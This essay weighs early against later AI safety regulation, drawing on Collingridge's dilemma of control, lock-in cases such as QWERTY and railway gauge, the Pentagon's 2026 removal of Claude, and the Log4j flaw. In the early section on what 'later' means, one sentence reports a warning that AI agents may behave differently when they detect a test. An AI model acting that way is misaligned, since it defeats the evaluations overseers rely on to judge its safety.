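# Is AI safety a problem for later? The case for building safeguards early, and the case for waiting

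## The argument for acting early, and the dilemma behind it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Much of this work fixes faults one at a time. For example, a developer finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, retrains the model and moves on to the next fault. Structural safety work builds rules, institutions and technical features that constrain many AI systems at once. Examples include a law that makes every developer show evidence of safety before selling a system, and software that labels the pictures or text it generates as machine-made.

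People who agree that AI safety work has value still disagree about when to do it. Some think society can deal with the dangers of present systems as they appear. Others argue that safeguards are easier to build before hospitals, banks and ministries depend on the systems, and before the systems are hidden inside other products.

Several people have recently argued for acting early. At the ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that developers should have to prove their systems safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. He expects that after an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, the public would demand an end to the whole enterprise, and trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution,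 speaking at the same event, wanted governance to begin with a system's design, not after its release. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argued in *The closing window for AI governance* that the chance to lay down foundational rules shrinks as deployment speeds up. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas wrote in a 2025 book that "we" must get AI governance right soon, because there may not be many more chances. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, quotes that line and asks who "we" are, given that states and technology companies hold different kinds of power and have little reason to use them towards a common end.

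### What "later" can mean

The reply that "this is a problem for later" can mean four different things, and evidence that refutes one of them may not refute the other three.

Calling AI safety a problem for later can mean that the harms are distant. That is a forecast, and new capabilities or incidents can overturn it. In mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that cybersecurity worries following Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview were starting to change thinking about red lines for uncontrollable systems. Even distant harms may call for early work on safeguards, because safeguards take time to build. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, so a harm five years away may leave legislators little time to start.

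Or the speaker may mean that someone will see any harm coming early enough to respond. That depends less on when the harm occurs than on how well tests can detect it in advance. Tabassi called the evidence from current AI testing thin, and warned that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) may behave differently when they detect a test.

A more modest claim is that a later response will be better informed, which is very likely true. Regulators in 2030 will know things about AI that nobody knows now, and economists call the value of keeping a choice open until then "option value". People disagree about what will happen in the meantime and whether the choice will stay open.

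Finally, the phrase can be a polite way of saying that existing law suffices. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, holds that new legislation is sometimes sensible but that the instinct to legislate is more often stronger than the case for it. Chesterman wants new red lines but agrees with much of this. He writes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under some jurisdiction, and that courts can handle complaints about bias or unsafe products by applying human rights norms and product liability law. Some of the gaps he lists are narrow. For example, maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many states make it an offence to leave a car unattended. To show the harm hasty legislation can do, he cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for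 sharing a password with a spouse. Someone who thinks existing law suffices isn't really asking for delay, since they think AI may never need much law of its own.

### Five premises

The argument for early structural work rests on five premises.

1. Changing AI systems and the practices around them gets costlier as AI spreads.
2. People will notice the need for change late, when the systems are already in wide use.
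3. Safeguards cost less when developers include them from the start than when somebody has to retrofit them, which means adding them to a system already built and in use.
4. Present knowledge is enough to choose useful safeguards.
5. Acting early and wrongly costs less than acting late.

Premises 1 and 3 are similar, but premise 1 can hold when premise 3 fails. For example, a software fix may stay easy to write while it becomes harder to get thousands of organisations to install it. In that case, it makes sense to invest in the power to compel an update, and writing the update itself is less urgent.

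The first three premises together show only that waiting has drawbacks, not that anyone knows what to build. If premise 4 is false, early action is premature, because the measure is chosen before enough is known to make it fit the problem. Premise 5 can partly rescue the argument, because choosing a measure doesn't require much foresight if it is easy to withdraw. But rules can become as hard to change as machines. The Centre for Future Generations calls for immediate action but concedes, in the same piece, that the AI Act risks being premature, that it could lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI develops, and that amending it will be difficult. These concessions make premise 5 harder for an advocate of early action to defend.

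Early action might not happen even if all five premises are true. Chesterman thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He points to the League of Nations and the United Nations, which each followed a world war, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He accepts that swift action is sometimes possible, and cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The Centre for Future Generations also suspects that serious international cooperation on AI may not happen until a grave incident forces it. If they are right, the practical use of early work may be to have measures drafted and tested before the crisis comes.

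### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Writers who want early action often appeal to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), he starts from the premise that a society can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if it knows that the technology has or will have harmful effects and can change the technology to avoid them. Collingridge thought that these two conditions seldom hold together. In a technology's early stages, control is possible, but nobody knows enough about the harmful social consequences to justify it. But, in his words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He named this the dilemma of control.

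Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they had no way to foresee air pollution, the trouble with leaded petrol or the strain on oil supplies. By the time he wrote, people knew about the harms but could do little about them. He called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn. Control becomes harder through entrenchment, in which other things come to depend on a technology, so that changing one part means changing many.

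Collingridge's claim is less absolute than it can sound, since he wrote that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves room for cases where it succeeds. Croy reconstructs it as a stricter logical dilemma in which early control is not possible and late control is not feasible, so control is either not possible or not feasible. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, about knowledge, and about who has the power to act. They also remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". This makes the dilemma hard to apply to AI, which could count as either because chatbots are already in daily use while agents have only begun to spread.

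The dilemma's control horn is roughly premise 1, and the late arrival of evidence is premise 2, but the prediction horn counts directly against premise 4. Anyone who cites Collingridge to argue that governments should regulate now, while they still can, has to explain why his other point, that early regulators do not know what to regulate, does not apply.

Some recent work moves quickly past this difficulty. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how well countries are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, cites the dilemma and concludes that the time to build governance infrastructure is now, while AI designs and institutions are still flexible. The paper does, though, ask for general capacity rather than a particular rule for sentient machines. Building capacity requires much less foresight than writing a detailed statute, so the conclusion holds in that weaker form.

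The dilemma also gets confused with the pacing problem, the observation that law changes more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on assessing AI policy proposals, distinguishes the two and treats slow law as making the dilemma worse. *The Moral Check* (2026) describes both but cites Collingridge's book as a source for the pacing problem. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, called the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem, with pre-emptive control as its implied solution.

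The dilemma seems to be more than the pacing problem of law moving slower than technology, because it arises from a technology being easiest to control before its effects are known. A parliament that could pass a good statute in an afternoon would have no pacing problem. Yet in 1908 it would still have had no idea that it needed a statute on leaded petrol, and by the 1970s its speed would not have made cities built around the car any cheaper to rebuild. The difference matters for policy because, if slow law were the only problem, governments could wait, provided that they learned to respond faster. At the Singapore conference, Google's head of government affairs, Karan Bhatia, proposed a remedy of that kind, with constant contact between regulators and industry, intelligence sharing, and steady revision of the regulatory options. This would help with late detection and slow drafting but do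 little about dependence that has already built up.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge did not conclude that governments should regulate early or rely on better forecasting. Bayesian decision theorists assign probabilities to possible outcomes and choose the action with the best expected result. Collingridge, who followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, thought this hopeless for a new technology, because the people deciding cannot even list the outcomes. He called this deciding under ignorance. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two ways out of the dilemma. Collingridge would have accepted the first, keeping regulation flexible, but not the second, trying to predict as early as possible the futures that a technology may bring.

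He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply. He considered this advice equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He also admitted that all of this is expensive.

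Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain what the advice means in practice. Collingridge defined a decision's control cost as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. When nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less money. He also preferred systems of many small units to systems of a few huge ones. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs of an inflexible technology, and traced them through nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also described how planners can trap themselves in what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear a shortage forecast high demand and build large power stations; consumers then adjust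 to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct.

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's ideas far more than they engage with them. They criticise the literature on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that tries to bring public values into technology early. Writers in that field use the dilemma to frame their problem, but they often reduce Collingridge's remedy to monitoring and a continual search for error. They leave out his preference for small scale, his emphasis on keeping options open, his distrust of dogmatic experts, and his insistence that people usually excluded from decisions about technology should have a say in them. The complaint does not apply to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, which notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable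 and that he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence.

The remedy applies to rules as well as to technology. An early AI rule or an AI deployment would pass Collingridge's test if its failures showed up soon and withdrawing it would do little damage. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, gave companies similar advice in Singapore. She said that before deciding how closely to monitor an AI agent, they should ask, among other things, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and that they should try low-risk pilots before high-risk deployments with many agents.

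Croy points out that correctability costs money, so a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. That decision requires estimating what monitoring will cost and how bad the errors will be, and Collingridge says this knowledge is missing at the start. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, since nobody knew to look for it. Being certain that some mistakes will occur doesn't help much, because they may turn out to be trivial. And where a problem is urgent, a less flexible course can be more reasonable (Croy mentions the search for a cure for AIDS). Every decision also closes some options and opens others, so the advice to keep options open must mean keeping the *desirable* ones open, and that requires predicting which ones they will be.

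Croy keeps the remedy but thinks Collingridge drew the line between ignorance and knowledge too sharply. Few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better, because they had a century of experience with cars. Predictions vary in how reliable they are, and the right amount of flexibility depends on that reliability. So he recommends that some of the alternatives under development be correctable, whereas Collingridge wanted all of them to be. For AI, this means premise 4 has to be judged separately for each safeguard. Regulators may know enough to require labels on synthetic images but not nearly enough to write a general standard for the behaviour of agents.

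Genus and Stirling argue that a policy of small, correctable steps is poorly suited to problems, such as climate change, that seem to need fast action on a large scale. Someone who expects AI to cause a sudden catastrophe could make the same objection, because people can't learn from a mistake before it does serious harm if it kills everyone or can't be undone.

### How the dilemma works in practice

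Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he observes that the most extreme form of the dilemma implies that no society can ever control the risks of its technology, which history plainly refutes. He therefore drops the simple sequence of early and late and asks how good the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control were in each case.

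Parson finds that societies have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and gives off gases that chemists understand. Even in these cases, regulation usually lagged. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", he writes, and the cleanup came afterwards. The delay was tolerable as long as nature did not suffer a sudden or irreversible collapse in the meantime.

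Nuclear power and civil aviation went well for a different reason. Knowledge was poor, because severe accidents are rare and have complex causes, but control was strong. There were a limited number of facilities, competent operators, several layers of backup, and hardly any political opposition to strict safety. Precautions were built into the equipment and daily routines, perhaps more than perfect knowledge would have justified. Parson makes a similar argument about scientific research that some experts feared might end in catastrophe, such as early genetic engineering and later experiments to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals. Knowledge was weaker still, but public funders could stop the work while they assessed it. He acknowledges that these successes are open to dispute, because a few decades without disaster may be too short a test, and in the research cases humanity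 may just have been lucky.

The hard cases include substances that people believed harmless until scientists discovered a new mechanism of damage. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons, the classic example, on a large scale when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy ozone. Other hard cases are technologies whose risks depend mostly on how people use them, like smartphones, and technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this last group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Rules that rely on the name to define what they cover will tend to include harmless things and miss dangerous ones, and small changes in the technology can put it outside the legal definition.

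That diagnosis still looks right for AI on knowledge, but on control the picture in 2026 is more mixed than the label suggests. Chesterman notes that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI gets built, how quickly, and with what safeguards. In Parson's terms that concentration is a favourable condition, and it is similar to that in the nuclear and aviation industries. But AI lacks the political agreement those industries had. Chesterman says technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal in practice. The people who control a technology may also be far from the places where it does damage. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI in robots and other physical machines, contrasts older automation, which the people near the machine controlled, with systems that their makers control but whose effects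 fall on workplaces downstream.

Parson proposes two ways to loosen the dilemma in which waiting for better knowledge would mean suffering serious harm first. The first is for risk assessors to take up questions more speculative than science usually permits, such as how people might want to use a new capability, and to try to put bounds on what could happen while stating their uncertainty openly. They would map possible routes to harm without having to prove that any of them is real. The second is for governments to accept early controls before they know the precise terms they want, even at the risk of controlling too much, and to write into those controls the power to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they gain experience. Agencies with technical competence would hold more of that authority, including some say over which technologies and uses the rules cover. Parson acknowledges that this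 would shift some power from elected bodies to experts, and that regulated companies would have reason to ask what recourse they have.

This favours early regulation more than Collingridge did, but keeps his central requirement that mistakes be easy to correct. It also relies less on premise 4, since a regulator who can adjust a rule need not get it right the first time. It relies more on premise 5, because being able to adjust a mistaken rule limits the harm only if officials actually loosen it. The Centre for Future Generations expects the AI Act to be hard to amend, which is a reason to doubt that they will.

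## How a technology becomes hard to change

The first premise of the argument for early action is that AI systems and the practices around them get harder to change as AI spreads. Economists and historians have described several reasons this can happen to a technology. It may become more useful as more people adopt it. Its parts may have to fit together, so that nobody can replace just one. Owners have spent money they can't recover, users have learned habits, and organisations that profit from the present arrangement defend it. Some of these reasons could apply to AI, while others may hardly apply.

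### Arthur's two technologies

The economist Brian Arthur modelled the first of these mechanisms, which economists call increasing returns to adoption, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. New users arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer A while half prefer B. Each user permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive. A technology's worth to a user is the value they place on its merits, plus a bonus for every person who has already adopted it. The bonus might come from improvements that makers discover through experience, or from the convenience of using what everyone else uses.

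Suppose that someone who prefers B values it at b on its merits and values A at a, and that each earlier adopter adds s. With n_A people already using A and n_B using B, this person gets a + s·n_A from A and b + s·n_B from B. They choose A once

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s.

If someone's preference for B is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value, that person will choose A once it leads by more than 10 adopters, even though they still like B better on its merits. From then on, new users choose A whichever technology they prefer, so A's lead keeps growing and B gains no more users.

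| A's lead, in adopters | What a person who prefers B chooses | Subsidy needed to bring that person back to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | none |
| 10 | either (they are worth the same) | any |
| 11 | A | more than 1 unit |
| 50 | A | more than 40 units |
| 100 | A | more than 90 units |

The right-hand column shows premise 1 in its simplest form. Each person who adopts A adds one unit to the amount needed to get the next user to choose something else. The column leaves out what it would take to get existing users to switch, because the model assumes they never give A up.

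Luck plays a large part in which technology wins. If A's supporters and B's supporters each prefer their own technology by 10 units, each technology wins half the time, and the market tips after about 120 adoptions on average. If A's supporters prefer it by 30 units and B's supporters still by only 10, A wins about three-quarters of the time.

The market can also settle on the technology that is worse for everybody. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives an example from Arthur's later work. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. Each new user picks A because it is worth more at the time, and after ninety adoptions it is worth 19. B would have been worth 31 after the same number. A safer AI design that was less useful at first could lose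 in the same way, even if it would have overtaken its rival with use.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, nobody owns A or B, so nobody can sell B below cost until enough people have joined. Companies do own most leading AI models, and they know the theory. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Eric Schmidt has said that Sun Microsystems based its launch of the Java programming language on Arthur's ideas. Customers can also drop an AI subscription or pay for two at once, whereas users in Arthur's model choose only once. And if the bonus from extra users eventually runs out, as Arthur acknowledged, both technologies can survive. His model therefore seems a better guide to shared standards and ways of working than to competition between chatbots.

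He also thought that the most common real case was simpler than his model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have adjusted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system, which engineers chose for sound reasons. This case is closer to the worry about AI, because a way of connecting AI systems to other software could be sensible today and dangerous once the systems can do more.

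### The dispute over the keyboard

Entrenchment becomes lock-in when people know of a better alternative but the cost of switching keeps the old technology in place. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) says that the inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the layout by trial and error between 1867 and 1873, while trying to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. Other typewriters soon avoided jamming altogether. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

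David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to QWERTY from the start. A typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the same layout. The more typists learned QWERTY, the easier it was for an employer with QWERTY machines to find staff, which gave the next typist a reason to learn it too. The typists' training became hard to change, while manufacturers could by then change a keyboard's layout cheaply, so they adopted QWERTY. All this grew from a small base, as there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

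The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the QWERTY story is false. Much of the case against QWERTY rested on a wartime US Navy experiment, in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they report that the Navy calculated speeds differently for the Dvorak and QWERTY groups, and that one of the adjustments cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to another researcher, August Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment himself.

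Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a test that the US General Services Administration commissioned in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. When they then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis add that QWERTY had real competition, since typists on other machines won contests and claimed speed records. In the 1930s a workshop could convert a typewriter to a new layout for $5. Computers later made the conversion practically free, but few people switched. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that no other keyboard was ever good enough to be worth the trouble.

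Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's main economic point, that retraining typists would cost more than it gained. But he notes that they never answered David's explanation that QWERTY won because independent schools and manuals taught touch typing on it first. He also cites an estimate by Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. So history probably left the world with a slightly worse keyboard that isn't worth replacing. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call that a market failure, because they reserve the term for mistakes that somebody could have corrected at a cost below the benefit. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that their classification was of limited use to historians and misleading about policy.

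QWERTY is a poor example for advocates of early action on AI, because the loss from keeping it was small and fell mostly on the people who could decide whether to switch. An unsafe AI system may do much of its harm to people who have no say in whether it is replaced.

Puffert's example of British coal wagons fits better. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small wagons with outdated brakes, many of them owned by collieries. The historian Peter Scott, whose research Puffert reports, found that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. The railways kept the old wagons because replacing them would have saved little until most were gone. The law also required the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. Parliament had meant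 these rules to protect wagon owners from unfair treatment by the railways, and the rules still protected the owners long after the wagons had become a burden.

Sunk investment did less to keep the wagons in use than one might expect. Puffert observes that obsolete equipment kept only because somebody has already paid for it lasts no longer than its service life. The wagons lasted because their owners had legal rights and because many parties would have had to change together. They were replaced soon after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, so the lock-in could be broken, but breaking it took an unusual degree of state power.

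### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes studied the spread of electric power between 1880 and 1930 and described a broader process he called technological momentum. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that a technology in wide use becomes hard to change. Engineers have learned its methods, factories make its specialised parts, and banks have invested in it. Government agencies, professional societies and schools add to the momentum. Hughes also thought that physical equipment carries old choices forward. Yale Paprika's *Building on Momentum* quotes his remark that durable objects project into the future the social characteristics they acquired in design.

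A technology with momentum keeps changing. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview, Hughes gives the example of General Motors, whose inventors mostly made minor adjustments to a technology on a set course. The cars kept improving but remained the same kind of car. A stream of new models is therefore weak evidence that anyone can easily change an industry's direction.

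Hughes did not think that momentum made technology uncontrollable. He told American Heritage that large electric networks spread slowly in England because the British valued their local governments, and regional networks did not suit the country's many small jurisdictions. Chicago built a few large power stations, while London built many small ones. The lack of a unified supply held back London's industrial development while Chicago's output grew quickly. Older institutions have inertia too, and here they slowed a new technology for many years. Hospitals and ministries may resist AI in the same way, which would give regulators more time than the speed of AI research suggests.

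### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove Anthropic, the AI supplier that makes the Claude models, from its systems. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Anthropic wanted explicit limits to stop the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on freedom to use it for all lawful purposes, and talks broke down in February 2026.

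In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign companies. An internal memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using the products in any work on defence contracts. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

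Claude was already hard to remove eight months after the contract. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary defending the decision, said, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop" (The Hans India, *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). People had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows inside the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Military Times found some users delaying the change and others planning to return to Claude once the dispute was settled. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

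Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ran out in early September. The designation still stood on 5 September, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Six days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was nearly finished.

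If the department kept to that schedule, the removal took about seven months, a month over the deadline. That is still much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders thought possible, and slightly less than the time Claude had been under contract. The episode supports premise 1, since eight months of use made Claude harder to remove, but not hard enough to stop a determined customer from leaving.

Other customers would probably find replacing a system harder in some ways and easier in others. The Pentagon can give orders to its staff and contractors, and one official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A regulator facing thousands of independent firms has no such authority over their daily work. But few firms have to certify software for classified networks, and that certification accounted for much of the expected delay. Certification is itself a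 safeguard, but a process strict enough to keep unsafe systems out will also slow the replacement of an approved system that turns out to be unsafe.

The Pentagon replaced one company's AI with other companies' AI. That is little evidence of how hard it would be for an organisation to give up AI altogether, though the return of some staff to Excel is some evidence. The Pentagon's reason for leaving also matters. Michael complained that Anthropic had built its policy preferences into the model, and the preferences in dispute were limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When customers can switch easily, they can escape a supplier's safeguards as well as a bad supplier. This is an argument for rules that bind all developers, because one developer's limits protect the public only as long as customers can't easily go elsewhere.

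### Which parts of AI are becoming entrenched

Individual models seem to be the easiest part to change. Developers often overtake one another, so it is hard for any model to become indispensable through its abilities alone. But a company may stay with a weaker model because its staff know how that model behaves.

Direct evidence of customers switching is less complete. The Hans India reports that some people moved from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and that Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. It gives no count of those who moved, and a person changing apps on a phone faces none of the obstacles that the Pentagon did. Habit keeps other users from switching. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model, users who had grown attached to it protested.

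Those protests may have made the withdrawal unpleasant for OpenAI, but it was not technically difficult, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can change or remove it for every customer at once. Car makers in the 1970s could not do this with cars already on the road. A developer loses this ability when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

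Replacing AI models quickly can also hide how entrenched other parts of the technology have become. The typewriters of the 1880s are obsolete, but most keyboards still use their QWERTY layout. If successive AI models share a flawed training method, or connect to other software in the same insecure way, replacing one model with the next won't fix the problem.

The history of railway gauge is the best guide to how interfaces and protocols, the agreed formats through which AI systems exchange requests with other programs, become hard to change. Puffert recounts that the engineer George Stephenson took the track width of 4 feet 8½ inches from a primitive coal tramway near Newcastle where he had worked. Most engineers have favoured a broader gauge, and none of the early equipment is still in use, but more than half of the world's railways have Stephenson's gauge. Track has to match wheels, and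 railways almost never replace all of both at the same time. Spain has put up with a change of gauge at the French border because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

AI agents need common formats too, and an early format without good security checks could outlast the models that first used it. This prediction is based on older technologies, and AI formats may be easier to change, because a programmer can write an adapter that translates between two of them. That is far easier than moving rails, and even North American railways converged quickly on one gauge once traffic between regions grew, partly because independent lines cooperated. Still, an adapter can only translate what both formats contain. If the old format has no field for the identity of the person who authorised an action, somebody has to persuade all its users to add one. Arthur's model probably fits these formats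 better than any other part of AI, since many protocols are open to everyone and each new user makes them more useful to the next.

The strongest direct support for premise 1 comes from workflows. The Pentagon's difficulties came largely from the prompts, routines and habits that people had built around Claude, and from the approvals that came with them. David's typists were in a similar position, but retraining them was simple apart from the weeks of practice it took. Rebuilding a targeting platform's workflows involves several organisations as well as the people who use it. Some of these difficulties are easy to prevent. A senior Pentagon official told Military Times that developers should not rely on a single tool, which is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

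Data looks less entrenched, at least in this case. Staff who lost Claude could still query their datasets in Excel, which suggests that the department had kept control of the data. A business that stores its customised model and past exchanges on a supplier's computers would have more to lose by leaving. Much depends on the contract's terms for taking data away, which a buyer can negotiate before signing.

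Any single AI firm appears to be replaceable. Anthropic went from being the only AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems to facing removal from them, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept selling its tools to customers outside defence work. Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the government and warned that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Palantir, which makes the Maven system, holds related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion. Companies with that much at stake will resist changes that threaten it, as the owners of the coal wagons did. The Pentagon's candidates to replace Anthropic were all large American developers, so the Pentagon remained dependent on the same small industry.

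Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for some safeguards than for others. As long as a few companies run the leading models on their own computers, a government that wants to change the models has to compel only those companies, however many customers they have. But changing how hospitals, banks or armies work with AI involves more organisations every month, and each has its own routines and approvals to redo.

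## Why the need for change may be noticed late

The second premise of the argument for early action is that people find out late that a change is needed. This matters if AI systems get harder to change as they spread, and how much it matters depends on how fast they become entrenched. Claude became awkward to remove from the Pentagon within about eight months, so if a fault stayed hidden for three months, a good part of the time in which correction is easy would be gone. The same delay would hardly matter for a railway gauge, which takes much longer to become entrenched.

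### Who can see infrastructure

*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) is an influential account of why people stop noticing the technology they depend on. Star and Ruhleder followed an attempt to connect some 1,400 worm biologists through a shared computer system. Most of the biologists they interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on to it. To explain why, Star and Ruhleder first listed eight properties that make something infrastructure.

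Infrastructure sits inside other structures and social arrangements, and people can use it without reassembling it or thinking about it each time. It reaches beyond a single event or site, and newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join the group that uses it. Infrastructure and working habits shape each other, as with the QWERTY keyboard. It connects to other tools through standards and builds on what was there before, as optical fibres follow old railway lines. It becomes visible when it breaks, such as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

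Star and Ruhleder were uneasy with the picture of infrastructure sinking into the background, though people often remember only the last property. A cook uses the water supply to make dinner, a plumber works on the same pipes, and a city planner treats them as a variable in a calculation. So infrastructure is invisible only to particular people. *Now You See It* (2021) goes further and disputes that breakdowns are especially good at revealing how infrastructure works. It compares two views of technology. In one of them, a system functions only because people constantly maintain and repair it, and those people presumably don't need a breakdown to notice it.

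The need to change an AI system may be noticed late if nobody is responsible for checking the parts its users can't see. A hospital that buys billing software with a language model inside sees little of how the software works. The software's maker can see more, but may know little about the model, which it rents from another company.

People also have to recognize a breakdown before it can prompt change. A bridge that washes out stops carrying traffic, but a system that leaks data or treats some applicants unfairly can keep working well for most of its users. Such a fault can go unnoticed because nobody knows the faulty component is there, or because nobody keeps a record of what it does. Even with good records, its effects may be spread so thinly that nobody traces them back to it.

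### Log4j, a component nobody had listed

The Log4j flaw of 2021 is a well-documented case of people not knowing that their software contained a particular component. Log4j is a free tool, maintained by volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, that programs use to log their own activity. In July 2013 its maintainers accepted a contributed feature that made it easier to store and retrieve data but had a serious flaw. An outsider who could get text into the log could also run code on the machine. Developers later built Log4j into thousands of other software packages.

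An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021, more than eight years after it entered the code. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), Apache released a fix on 10 December, a day after people began discussing the flaw in public. Government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, and within five days one internet company was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

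Writing the fix took just over two weeks. Finding every place that needed it was much harder, because Log4j had no customer list and there was no list of the products that contained it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours, or roughly sixteen years of work for one person, protecting its own networks. The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, and recommended that organisations keep accurate inventories of their software.

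The damage, however, was smaller than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw before it became public. This could mean that noticing a fault late often does less harm than people fear, or that the enormous response worked. The Board had trouble judging how much attackers had exploited the flaw, because many organisations don't collect that information and nobody compiles it across industries.

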